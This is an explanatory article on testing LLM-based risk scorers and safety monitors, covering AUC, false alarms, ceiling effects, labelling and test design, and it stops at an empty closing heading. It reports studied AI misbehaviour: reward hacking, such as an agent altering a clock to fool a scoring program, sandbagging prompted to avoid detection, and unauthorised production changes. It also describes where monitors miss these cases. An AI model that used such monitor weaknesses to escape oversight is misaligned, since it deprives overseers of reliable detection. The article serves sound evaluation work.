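# Checking whether an LLM risk scorer separates good outcomes from bad: ceiling effects and weak discrimination in safety monitors

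## What a risk scorer does and what its scores must show

A risk scorer is a language model that reads another AI model's output, or the record of an AI agent's actions, and gives it a number for how dangerous or suspicious it is. A developer then sets a rule, called a gate, that blocks the output or holds it for human review if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise lets it pass. Most scorers also write out some reasoning, called the rationale, along with the score. Researchers also call these models by other names, including monitor, judge and reviewer, and may call the number a suspicion score or a severity score.

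Developers give this work to models because there is far too much text for people to read. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's small team had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The team gave much of the reading to AI models and spent roughly $400,000 on them.

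OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of its Sol model use tools. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are still poorly understood.

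### From an output to a decision

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. To upload a file to an outside server, for example, it has to request approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a model handles that request in place of the user. The reviewing model receives a compact transcript (the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their results) and the exact action the agent proposes, but not the agent's private reasoning. It decides whether the action should run and returns a rationale. If it approves, the upload goes ahead; if it denies the request, the agent receives the rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

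An early version of the reviewer made that decision with a risk score. According to a mirrored copy of the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)* (2026), it automatically approved all actions that scored below 80 and no others, regardless of the rationale.

Other scorers use other scales, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and a developer can set two thresholds on one scale so that, for example, 1 to 4 passes, 5 to 7 goes to a person, and 8 to 10 stays blocked. The monitor in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reads the agent's tool calls and their outputs, writes its reasoning and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. That scale did significantly better than a yes or no when the monitor had to keep false alarms rare. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives another, practical reason to prefer a scale.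 Whoever builds a yes-or-no monitor fixes the threshold in advance, whereas a score lets the person who has to deal with the alarms choose it.

A scorer sometimes returns no usable score, and how the system handles this is easy to overlook. The early Codex reviewer blocked the action after a timeout, a malformed answer or any other error. The monitor in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* defaults to a score of 5 when it refuses or gets the format wrong. That default is sensible for research, but a live system with a threshold of 7 would treat every refusal as a pass.

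### Scoring before the action and scoring after it

A risk scorer can assess an action before it runs or assess the record afterward. Auto-review assesses actions before they run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) follows 10,000 agent actions in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after three it stopped for the user. A scorer that blocks actions can prevent harm, but it has to answer quickly, it can use only what has happened so far, and each mistaken denial interrupts someone's work.

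Apollo Research studied the other arrangement, in which the scorer grades whole finished records, often in large batches, and a user then looks for the worst of them. The scorer's input includes how each record ends, and it doesn't have to run quickly, but the damage may already have happened.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of its internal monitoring system. Activation probes, which are small detectors that examine a model's internal activity, come first. A model-based reviewer follows, then an investigative agent and further automated investigation, and people respond at the end. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms from them. For its most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic, OpenAI skips the probes, and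 the reviewer reads the record at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work.

A probe that flags too much is tolerable in such a chain because a later stage can sort its flags, but a reviewer that flags too much leaves the sorting undone. False alarms can do harm even when nothing blocks the action automatically. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

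### The basic measures

Testing a risk scorer requires cases whose outcomes were established independently of it. A good outcome is an output or action that was in fact acceptable, and a bad outcome is one that was not. Suppose a test has 50 bad outcomes and 200 good ones, and at a threshold of 7 the scorer flags 45 of the bad and 20 of the good. Suppose also that in real use 10 of every 10,000 records are bad.

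| Measure | Meaning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (also called recall) | Share of bad outcomes flagged | 45 / 50 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of good outcomes flagged | 20 / 200 = 10% |
| Base rate | Share of bad outcomes in real traffic | 10 / 10,000 = 0.1% |
| Precision in real traffic | Share of flagged cases that are bad | 9 / (9 + 999) ≈ 0.9% |

In the last line, the scorer catches 9 of the 10 bad records but also flags a tenth of the 9,990 good ones, or 999, so a reviewer opens about 112 alarms for each bad record found. Precision in the test was much higher, at 45 out of 65 (69%), because a fifth of the test cases were bad. Precision from a test set carries over to real traffic only if the base rates match, which they rarely do.

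*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), which examines monitors with high false positive rates, cites earlier research finding that repeated false warnings can erode users' trust and make them less willing to respond to the next alert. Hall and Thompson found a trade-off between false alarms and missed cases when they tested models on real transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for METR. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a benchmark task) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding a capability). Hall and Thompson judge this extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but they do not think the models they tested are a feasible way to catch almost every instance.

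All of these figures except the base rate belong to one threshold. The AUC (some papers write AUROC) describes the order of the scores across every threshold at once. Pick one bad outcome and one good outcome at random, and then

AUC = P(the bad one scores higher) + ½ P(the two tie).

Suppose two bad outcomes score 9 and 7, and three good ones score 7, 3 and 2. Of the six pairs of one bad and one good outcome, the bad one scores higher in five and ties in one, so the AUC is (5 + ½) / 6 ≈ 0.92. Scoring every bad outcome above every good one gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A scorer that gives every case a 10 also gets 0.5, since every pair is a tie.

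A scorer can have a high AUC and still be unusable as a gate. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* objects that AUC covers the whole range of false positive rates, including high ones that would produce more alarms than reviewers could check. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of weaker models monitoring stronger ones, the operator first fixes the false positive rate α that human reviewers can handle, then sets the threshold q on good records so that at most a fraction α of them score above it. The better scorer puts more of the bad records above q.

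Under that rule, a scorer catches no bad records if too many good records get the top score. Suppose α is 5% and 30% of the good records score 10 out of 10. Any threshold below 10 flags at least 30% of the good records, which is six times the allowed rate. The threshold must therefore be 10, and because no record can score above 10, the scorer flags nothing, even if every bad record scored 10.

### Wrong level and wrong order

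A thermometer that always reads five degrees high shows 25 on a day of 20 degrees and 35 on a day of 30. The warmer day still gets the higher reading, and anyone who knows about the error can subtract five. A thermometer stuck at its maximum of 50 shows 50 on both days, so no correction can recover which day was warmer.

The first fault is poor calibration, meaning that the level of a score doesn't match what that level is supposed to mean. When all scores are too high or too low by about the same amount and keep their order, the error is an offset, and moving the threshold corrects for it. The stuck thermometer lacks separation, the degree to which bad outcomes score higher than good ones. AUC measures only separation, so adding two points to every score leaves it unchanged, provided no score is capped at the end of the scale.

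Apollo Research measured both properties for 16 language models on 2,904 records of coding sessions, most containing a failure the researchers had inserted. It measured order with Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely. It measured level with mean absolute error, the average distance in points from a reference score. Some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to give high scores, while the Claude models gave lower scores on average. Two cases from the study illustrate the difference. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests instead ran a full production pipeline and changed production data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent committed a file containing a website token that is public by design.

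| Scorer | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

Opus 4.8 scored the production run three points too low, so a gate at 7 would have let it through. A gate at 4 or 5 would have stopped it and let the token case through. No threshold separates the two cases with GPT-5.5, which scored both at 7, or with Sonnet 4.6, which gave both the same score at the bottom of the scale. Two cases are too few to rank the models. Over the full set, GPT-5.5 ordered the records only slightly less well than Opus 4.8, the best single model, whose scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Apollo Research points out that the reference scores also came from a pipeline of language models, so a high correlation means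 agreement with that pipeline.

A scorer has a ceiling effect when so many cases get the top score, or close to it, that their scores no longer distinguish them. The term comes from educational and psychological testing. If an exam is too easy, much of the class gets full marks, and the results don't show which of those students knows more. Giving them the same exam again or moving the pass mark would not help. On a risk scorer, full marks mean maximum danger. A ceiling effect can arise in several ways, including from an offset large enough to push ordinary cases to the top of the scale.

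### Catching bad outcomes by flagging nearly everything

Suppose a second scorer in the invented test gives 8 or more to 96% of all records, good or bad. It flags 48 of the 50 bad outcomes and 192 of the 200 good ones. Its true positive rate is 96%, compared with 90% for the first scorer, so somebody who tested both only on bad outcomes would prefer it. But in real traffic its precision is 0.1%, the same as the base rate, so reviewers would find bad outcomes just as often by opening records at random.

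A scorer's warnings can be accurate even if it would give the same score to anything, so reading a few of them will not necessarily expose the problem. Almost any long agent session contains something that a fluent writer can present as a risk, such as a credential in a file, a deletion or a network call. In a study by Apollo Research, GPT-5.4 Nano gave a public token a score of 8 after constructing a worst-case story about its exposure. The rationales in that study averaged about 1,100 to 2,800 characters, and their length had practically no correlation with the quality of the scores. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) warns that such rationales are often composed afterwards to fit a judgment, and that nobody should trust them as an account of what caused it.

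Ruling out this failure takes two figures, one from bad outcomes and one from good ones. Trębacz and colleagues report both for Auto-review. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached (by weakening security settings, for instance) and, across three kinds of attack, 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in text that the agent reads. It approved 99.1% of real requests from inside OpenAI. A reviewer that denied everything would have stopped every synthetic case but approved none of the real requests, so Auto-review clearly distinguishes the two groups. How far this result generalizes depends on the cases. The dangerous ones were synthetic, while the ordinary ones were real and counted as acceptable because users had approved them. Trębacz and colleagues note that users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding the consequences.

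## Assembling good and bad outcomes to test the scorer on

Before collecting test cases, a developer has to decide what makes an outcome bad. "Dangerous" can describe a topic, a risky attempt or harm that occurred, and a scorer that rates the topic can look useless when the labels record whether harm occurred.

This example uses 100 invented records of a coding agent at work. In 40, the agent deletes data from a company's live database. In 10 of those 40, it does so without permission, and in 2 of those 10, the company permanently loses data. The scorer gives 9 to every record that contains a deletion and 2 to every other record.

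| What counts as bad | Bad records | AUC on all 100 records | AUC on the 40 deletion records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes live data | 40 | 1.00 | Undefined (no good records) |
| The agent deletes it without permission | 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| The company permanently loses data | 2 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The scorer gives all 40 deletion records the same score, so among them it is no better than guessing at finding unauthorised deletions or lost data. Its AUC of 0.83 on the full set comes entirely from the 60 records that contain no deletion. A developer who saw only that figure might install the scorer as a gate against unauthorised deletions, then find that it blocks every deletion.

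For a gate, the attempt is usually the right thing to label, because the gate has to decide before any harm occurs. Whether the company then loses data may depend on a backup that isn't in the record, so a label based on the loss would penalise the scorer for information it didn't have. Someone who searches finished records for incidents may have good reason to label the harm instead.

In October 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of agent records. METR chose to label attempts at misbehaviour because it is unclear what success would mean for many kinds of misbehaviour, and because failed attempts may appear before models become competent at the same behaviour.

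Some labels describe the agent rather than its actions. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) labels each output in two ways: whether it contains a hack, and whether the model that produced it was trained on a flawed reward that encourages hacking. If such a model produces an honest output and the monitor flags it, the flag is correct under the second label but a false alarm under the first.

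The developer should write down the definition of "dangerous" before running the scorer and put the same definition in the scorer's prompt. Otherwise, a low AUC may only mean that the prompt and the labels define "dangerous" differently.

### When the label is at fault

Even with a clear definition, people mislabel some cases, and others are borderline. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, reports that GPT-5 as a judge missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 1% of the solutions that contained none. All of the misses and most of the false alarms were ambiguous edge cases. The miss rate therefore reflects how the labellers classified borderline cases more than the judge's ability to recognise plain cheating.

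A small share of wrong labels can also inflate the measured false positive rate. MALT contains 8,229 records that METR presumes benign but did not review by hand, and METR expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. A flawless scorer would flag all of those mislabeled records and appear to have a false positive rate of 6%, which is above the 5% that METR says it has the capacity to review. METR therefore reports its monitoring results only on records that people checked.

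When the scorer and a label disagree, a second person should label the case again without seeing the score or the rationale, because a fluent rationale can sway a reviewer. The same person should also relabel a random sample of the cases where the scorer and label agreed. Relabelling only the disagreements can improve the scorer's result but never worsen it, because every correction moves a label towards the score. If two careful people still disagree about a case, that case should go in a separate group with its own results.

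### Where the bad outcomes come from

Natural failures are the most convincing test cases but the hardest to find. METR looked for them in its existing evaluation runs by checking anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using some automated classification. People then reviewed every hack before it was added to the MALT dataset. METR counts 103 natural examples of reward hacking, although its summary table lists 98 runs, five of which have two labels. It found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging.

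A scorer that catches these runs can detect failures that agents really produce. But the search is more likely to find failures that leave an odd score or a telltale word, so the set may miss less obvious hacks. If an automated classifier helped find the cases, a similar scorer will also tend to do well on them.

Developers can get more bad outcomes by instructing a model to misbehave. METR used system prompts to make Claude 3.7 Sonnet sabotage tasks, imitate a weaker model or refuse on a pretext, and told it to avoid getting caught. This produced 1,505 runs. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instructions, which would have identified the bad runs, so METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit those mentions out. METR also had it edit the reasoning from every other run, so that signs of editing would not identify the bad ones.

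Even so, METR considers many of the prompted examples obvious and says agents might manage something subtler. A high detection rate on such cases is therefore weak evidence that the scorer would catch a careful saboteur. A low rate is more informative, because a scorer that misses blatant sabotage is unlikely to catch subtle sabotage.

A developer can also insert a failure into a real record, as Apollo Research did in its study of coding agents. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes this method for HackBench, a test built from records of AI agents doing research. The researchers insert a reward-hacking command into a real record and audit the result, so they know exactly which command is bad. This lets them check whether a monitor finds the right place as well as whether it raises an alarm, since a scorer can flag the right record for the wrong reason. Over 169 records, the best monitor,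 Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

When a command is inserted into a record to create a failure, the rest of the record may not fit it, and a scorer may react to the inconsistency instead of the cheating. Inserting harmless commands into other records by the same method tests for this, because a scorer that reacts to the editing will flag those too.

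Matched pairs give the clearest evidence of what changes a score. The two records differ only in that one contains the violation, so any difference in score beyond random variation must come from the violation. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes a tool that generates such cases from an existing dataset. It makes some edits that change the meaning, which should change the score, and others that change only the formatting, wording or length, which should not. In preliminary experiments with four judges, the superficial edits alone caused failures, and no judge was reliable in every setting. The same approach can show whether a record's length alone changes its score.

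*hacktrace* (2026) uses a looser form of matching. It compares good and bad attempts at the same programming problem, computes an AUC for each problem that has both, and averages the AUCs with equal weight. Of the 315 test problems, 239 had both good and bad attempts. Because each comparison is within a single problem, a scorer can't raise its average AUC by giving high scores to unusual problems.

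A scorer can order every matched pair correctly and still be unusable as a gate. Suppose the bad and good records score 3 and 2 in one pair, and 9 and 8 in another. Both pairs are in the right order, but the good record at 8 scores above the bad record at 3. The AUC across all four records is therefore 0.75, and any threshold low enough to flag both bad records also flags the good record at 8. The test set needs matched pairs and also a broader set of cases that a single threshold has to handle.

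### Good outcomes that look alarming

A scorer can get a nearly perfect AUC by rating the topic alone if the bad cases involve deleted data and stolen passwords while the good ones involve spelling corrections. For each kind of bad outcome, the test set needs good outcomes with the same surface features. Unauthorised deletions should be matched with deletions that the user requested, and credential theft with cases where an agent reads a password for the purpose it was issued for or a token that is public by design. An authorised break-in by a penetration tester's agent also counts as a good outcome.

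METR's prompt for its monitors suggests more candidates. It tells them not to count approximations that the task allows, or extra tests that an agent adds without changing the existing ones. Both can look like cheating to someone skimming.

MALT also shows that a test is easier when it leaves out confusing cases. In its main results, METR compared reward hacking only with benign runs, leaving out runs with other misbehaviour. When it added those runs as negatives, false positives rose, especially for the reward-hacking monitors, which tended to flag sandbagging as hacking. METR suspects its prompts were not specific enough. This confusion may not matter much for a gate that should stop any misbehaviour, but it does matter if different alarms go to different teams.

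A test set also needs a random sample of ordinary records, because the false positive rate in daily use depends mostly on them. Results for the two kinds of good outcome should be reported separately, because a merged AUC depends on how many of each the developer included. For example, adding 60 easy records to the test raised the invented scorer's AUC from 0.50 to 0.83.

### Strong separation on MALT

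The full dataset contains 10,919 records from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR tested its monitors on the 2,690 records that people had reviewed. Of these, 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed some labelled behaviour. Each monitor read a record in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk for context, and returned a reason and a score from 0 to 10. METR used the same prompts for every model and did little to improve them.

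The best monitor was GPT-5.

| Behaviour | Best AUC | Share caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 87% |
| Sandbagging | 0.91 | 78% |

In these results, a general-purpose model with a simple prompt separated good outcomes from bad on long agent records, which counts against any general claim that language models cannot do so. Access to the agent's reasoning helped considerably with detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It made little difference for reward hacking, although few of the hacks came with visible reasoning. A hack usually leaves evidence in the code, while sandbagging may leave only a poor answer.

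METR nevertheless found clear misses. In one run, an agent told to speed up some code altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the true time. An o4-mini monitor gave the record a 0 and praised its valid optimisations. The estimates are also imprecise because there were few hacks. For o4-mini, the AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.89.

Another reason for caution is that the mix of models differs between the benign and bad runs in the reviewed set. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 benign runs. OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the 98 reward-hacking runs and only one benign run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the prompted sandbagging runs and no benign ones. A scorer that gave o3's style higher risk scores than Claude's would partly separate benign runs from bad ones even if it could not detect bad behavior. METR did not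 train its monitors on these records, so they could not have learned this pattern from them, and giving the monitors the name of the model that produced a record did not change their sandbagging results. A scorer trained on MALT could learn the pattern, so it would need to be tested on good and bad outcomes from the same models.

METR considers strong performance on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks, but *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the dataset is at least harder than most. It tested six models on 5,021 cases from six sources, including MALT. The highest AUC over all sources together was 0.962. But for the four strongest models tested on every source, AUC was 7.7 to 12.2 points lower on MALT and TRACE, the two sets of multi-turn tool use, than on the rest. The share of hacks these models caught at a common threshold was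 25 to 28 points lower.

Quan and colleagues caution that these sources also differ in length, task and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause of the drop. They also explain that pooling can inflate a scorer's AUC, because ranking an easy hack from one source above an easy good outcome from another counts as a success. Pooling can also lower the AUC. GPT-5 Nano had an AUC of 0.817 on the pooled cases but averaged 0.857 within the sources. Anyone who combines several datasets should report results for each one separately.

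### Near-chance separation in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal, reports much worse results for judges that decide whether a jailbreak has worked. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open-weight models, either directly or through one of four attacks, and compared four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) with human labels.

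The labellers rated each output from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, a weakness that changing the threshold could not fix. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of that model's answers to direct requests and on up to 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. The sample was balanced, so guessing would give 50%. The judges' average scores also had no clear relation to the human ratings.

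The paper gives the total number of samples as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The second figure looks like a slip, because the researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid for labels on another 4,272, which makes 6,642. The paper also gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but by those counts the percentages are swapped. The counts are probably right, since the paper also says that outputs become rarer as the harm rating rises. If so, more than three quarters of the labelled outputs were harmless, although the paper calls the set "relatively balanced".

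The researchers chose these outputs by first running another judge, StrongREJECT, over everything the attacks had produced. People labelled only what it flagged as harmful. One attack tries each request up to 10,000 times, and most attempts end in a refusal or irrelevant text, so labelling them all would have used up the budget. But the filter also removed the good outcomes that are easiest to recognise.

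An invented example shows how much this can lower an AUC. An attack produces 100 harmful outputs and 900 harmless ones, of which 800 are plain refusals and 100 merely sound harmful. A judge scores a random harmful output above a random refusal 99% of the time, but above a random harmful-sounding output only 55% of the time. Over all the outputs,

AUC = (800 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.55) / 900 ≈ 0.94.

If a filter removes the refusals and leaves everything else, the same judge has an AUC of 0.55.

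The real filter also discarded harmful outputs that StrongREJECT had missed, with an unknown effect on the AUC. The harmless outputs it kept may have been unusually hard for these judges, because automated judges make some of the same mistakes. Each judge was also considerably less accurate on cases that the other three got wrong. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged outputs, and weighting them by how common they were, would show how the judges perform on all outputs.

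Whether the filtered figure is relevant depends on where the scorer will be used. If it reviews only what an earlier detector has flagged, the filtered set is a fair test and the result is worrying. The figure also matters to anyone who uses a judge's verdicts to report an attack's success rate, which was the researchers' main concern. If the scorer reads all traffic, the filtered AUC probably understates how well it separates good outcomes from bad.

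The choice of judges also limits the conclusion. All four are 2024 classifiers fine-tuned for the task, and the HarmBench classifier is based on Llama 2. The paper has no results for current general-purpose models that reason before they score. Its labels also record whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work, so a judge that gave high scores only to usable instructions would appear less accurate.

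Such judges also have weaknesses that case selection cannot explain. *Know Thy Judge* reports that changing only the style of outputs could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A scorer that performed well on one model's outputs may therefore need a new test when it is used on another's.

### Comparing known groups when there are no labels

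If no suitable labelled cases exist, for instance because no benchmark covers the scorer's intended language or sector, a developer can still compare two groups that ought to differ. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, used pairs of models of the same size, one with its safety training intact and one "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the internal feature that makes it refuse. The models in a pair have similar abilities but differ in refusal, so their safety scores should differ.

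The test used eight Norwegian scenarios. A language model called the auditor questioned each target model over several turns, and a judge scored the conversations. The researchers ran all eight scenarios ten times for each model and computed the AUC between the ten normal runs and the ten abliterated ones. The scores they tested included two of the 38 in Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. One measures how concerning the model's behaviour is, and the other measures unprompted bizarre behaviour. The results below all use the same judge and auditor.

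| Model size (parameters) | "Concerning": AUC | "Bizarre behaviour": AUC | 95% interval for "bizarre behaviour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.645–0.970 |
| 9 billion | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.180–0.635 |
| 35 billion | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.350–0.725 |

The "concerning" score had an AUC of at least 0.99 for every combination of judge, auditor and model size that the researchers accepted as reliable. The score for bizarre behaviour separated the groups only for the smallest model. Its intervals are wide because each group had just ten runs, so its AUC of 0.39 is not good evidence that it ranked the groups backwards.

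The bizarre-behaviour score depended strongly on which model was under test and hardly at all on the judge or auditor, so it would have looked trustworthy if judged on consistency alone. But it varied with the model's size instead of its safety. It may still be a good measure of bizarre behaviour, since removing a model's refusals need not make it behave strangely. The comparison shows only that the score cannot be used to measure this safety difference.

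The questioning can also be too hard. With one of the judges, using a stronger auditor lowered the AUC of the researchers' own scoring tool from 0.970 to 0.890 for the smallest model. The stronger auditor pushed the normal models' safety scores down towards those of the abliterated models, which were already near the bottom of the scale. A scorer can therefore appear to separate models poorly because the test makes them all fail.

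Passing a known-group test is weaker evidence than passing a test with labelled outcomes. A normal model sometimes gives a harmful answer and an abliterated one often gives a harmless answer, so the group an output comes from does not establish whether that output is harmful. Each run also combines eight scenarios, which evens out mistakes that would matter to a gate handling one output at a time. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that abliteration tests differences in refusal, not every kind of unsafe behaviour. An agent that quietly sabotages its work may never receive a request it should refuse. A scorer that cannot separate the groups is a poor candidate for a gate against harmful compliance, but a scorer that passes still needs a test on individual outcomes labelled by people.

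## Plotting the scores to find ceilings, offsets and ties

The first check on a labelled test set is to count how many good and bad outcomes got each score. The table shows these counts for two invented scorers, each of which scored 100 good and 100 bad outcomes from 1 to 10.

| Score | Scorer A: good | Scorer A: bad | Scorer B: good | Scorer B: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 5 | 70 |
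| 9 | 35 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 15 | 10 | 70 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 9.05 | 9.30 | 8.35 | 9.65 |

Both scorers give every case a high score, so a gate at 7 would block all 200 cases with either one. Raising the gate to 10 makes Scorer B useful, because it then catches 70% of bad outcomes and blocks 5% of good ones. With Scorer A, a gate at 10 catches 50% of bad outcomes and blocks 40% of good ones, while a gate at 9 catches 85% of bad outcomes and blocks 75% of good ones. The AUC is 0.57 for A and 0.91 for B.

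Ties account for only part of A's poor discrimination. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of one good and one bad outcome, A gives both outcomes the same score in 3,425. In the other 6,575, the bad outcome scores higher only 60% of the time. Breaking the ties would help only if the scorer had information that its printed scores leave out.

A bar chart with one bar per score for each group makes these patterns easier to see. A single bar for "8 to 10" would make A and B look much more alike than they are. If the groups differ in size, the bars should show percentages, because raw counts would make the bars for 200 good outcomes much taller overall than those for 50 bad ones. Default scores need a separate bar. Otherwise, the default fives from the monitor in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* would look like moderately suspicious records.

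### Patterns in the plot

| Pattern | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Effect on a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ceiling | Mostly at 10 | Mostly at 10 | No threshold works well |
| Ceiling for bad outcomes only | Mostly well below 10 | Mostly at 10 | Harmless |
| Offset | Higher than they should be | Higher by about the same amount | Harmless once the threshold moves |
| Floor | Mostly at 1 | Many at 1 | Misses the bad outcomes at 1 |
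| Bunching | On a few values | On the same few values | Few thresholds to choose from |

A scorer can show more than one of these patterns. Scorer A has a shared ceiling. Scorer B has a ceiling mostly for bad outcomes, an offset (it gives 8 to ordinary good outcomes) and scores bunched on three values.

When many bad outcomes get the maximum score, a gate can still catch them, because their scores only have to be above the threshold. But someone who wants to read the worst records first can't use the score to order 70 records that all have a 10.

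An offset and a shared ceiling can produce the same error rates, which is one reason to plot the scores. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares defences for AI agents on the AgentDojo benchmark. One of them, Sentinel, flagged about 90% of the benign cases and 95% of the risky ones. If those flags came from a score, the benign cases might be just above the threshold and the risky ones far above it, in which case a higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms. But both groups might instead be at the maximum score, and then raising the threshold wouldn't remove any false alarms.

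An offset can also create a ceiling effect. Suppose a new prompt adds one point to every score from Scorer B, but the maximum stays at 10. The 25 good outcomes at 9 join the 5 already at 10, and the 25 bad outcomes at 9 join the 70 already there. A gate at 10 used to block 70% of the bad outcomes and 5% of the good ones, and it now blocks 95% and 30%. Subtracting the point from every score won't restore the old rates, because the original 9s and 10s now have the same score.

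A floor is the same problem at the other end of the scale. A developer would want only good outcomes to get the lowest score. If many bad ones get it too, the gate can catch them only by flagging every record. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of models that judged whether a product matched a shopper's search. Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku gave most relevant products scores of at least 0.5 and most irrelevant ones at most 0.4. A smaller ranking model gave many relevant products low scores, so a threshold at 0.5 would have missed them.

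Divekar and Majumder's judges also show that scores can bunch together and still separate outcomes well. Their prompt had the Claude models express certainty with one of six phrases, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". The researchers converted these phrases to numbers, so the raw scores could take only about a dozen values.

Bunched scores leave few thresholds to choose from. Scorer B uses only three values, so apart from flagging everything, it can either catch 70% of bad outcomes with 5% false alarms or catch 95% with 30% false alarms. A team that could handle 10% false alarms would have to settle for the 5% setting, and one that could handle only 3% would have no usable threshold.

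### Signs that need no labels

Labels are expensive, and a developer may have thousands of scored records without any. Three figures are still available:

- the share of records at the maximum score
- the number of distinct values the scorer uses
- the share of tied pairs, or the chance that two records drawn at random have the same score

The last figure is the sum of the squared shares of records at each score. The next table gives all three figures for Scorers A and B, on the invented test set and on ordinary traffic in which 0.1% of records are bad. The traffic figures are based on the assumption that good and bad outcomes have the same score distributions as in the test set.

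| Sign | A, test set | B, test set | A, traffic | B, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the maximum | 45% | 38% | 40% | 5% |
| Distinct values | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Tied pairs | 35% | 34% | 32% | 55% |

On the test set, these figures barely distinguish the useless scorer from the useful one. Half of the test cases are bad, so a scorer could be right to give a large share of the cases a ten.

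Ordinary traffic is more revealing because bad outcomes are rare there. Scorer A gives 40% of the traffic a 10. If the developer is confident that at most 1% of the traffic is bad, they can conclude without labels that at least 39 of every 40 tens are false alarms. The share of tied pairs is misleading, though. Scorer B has more ties than A in traffic because it gives most good outcomes an 8, but ties among good outcomes don't make a gate work any worse.

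A crowded top score doesn't prove that a scorer discriminates poorly. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded 2,284 answers for quality from 0 to 5 and gave 78.9% of them a 5, so at least 62% of all pairs tied. Yet on two of the six benchmarks, where answers could be checked for correctness, the same judge had an AUC of 0.913. Unlike in a risk scorer, a high score here means a good answer, and the 5s may have gone mostly to answers that deserved them.

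Good-looking figures are even weaker evidence. A scorer that picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random puts 10% of records at the maximum, uses all ten values and ties 10% of pairs, but it doesn't separate good outcomes from bad. These signs are useful for deciding which scorer to investigate first, but showing that a scorer separates outcomes requires labelled outcomes.

### Causes with experimental support

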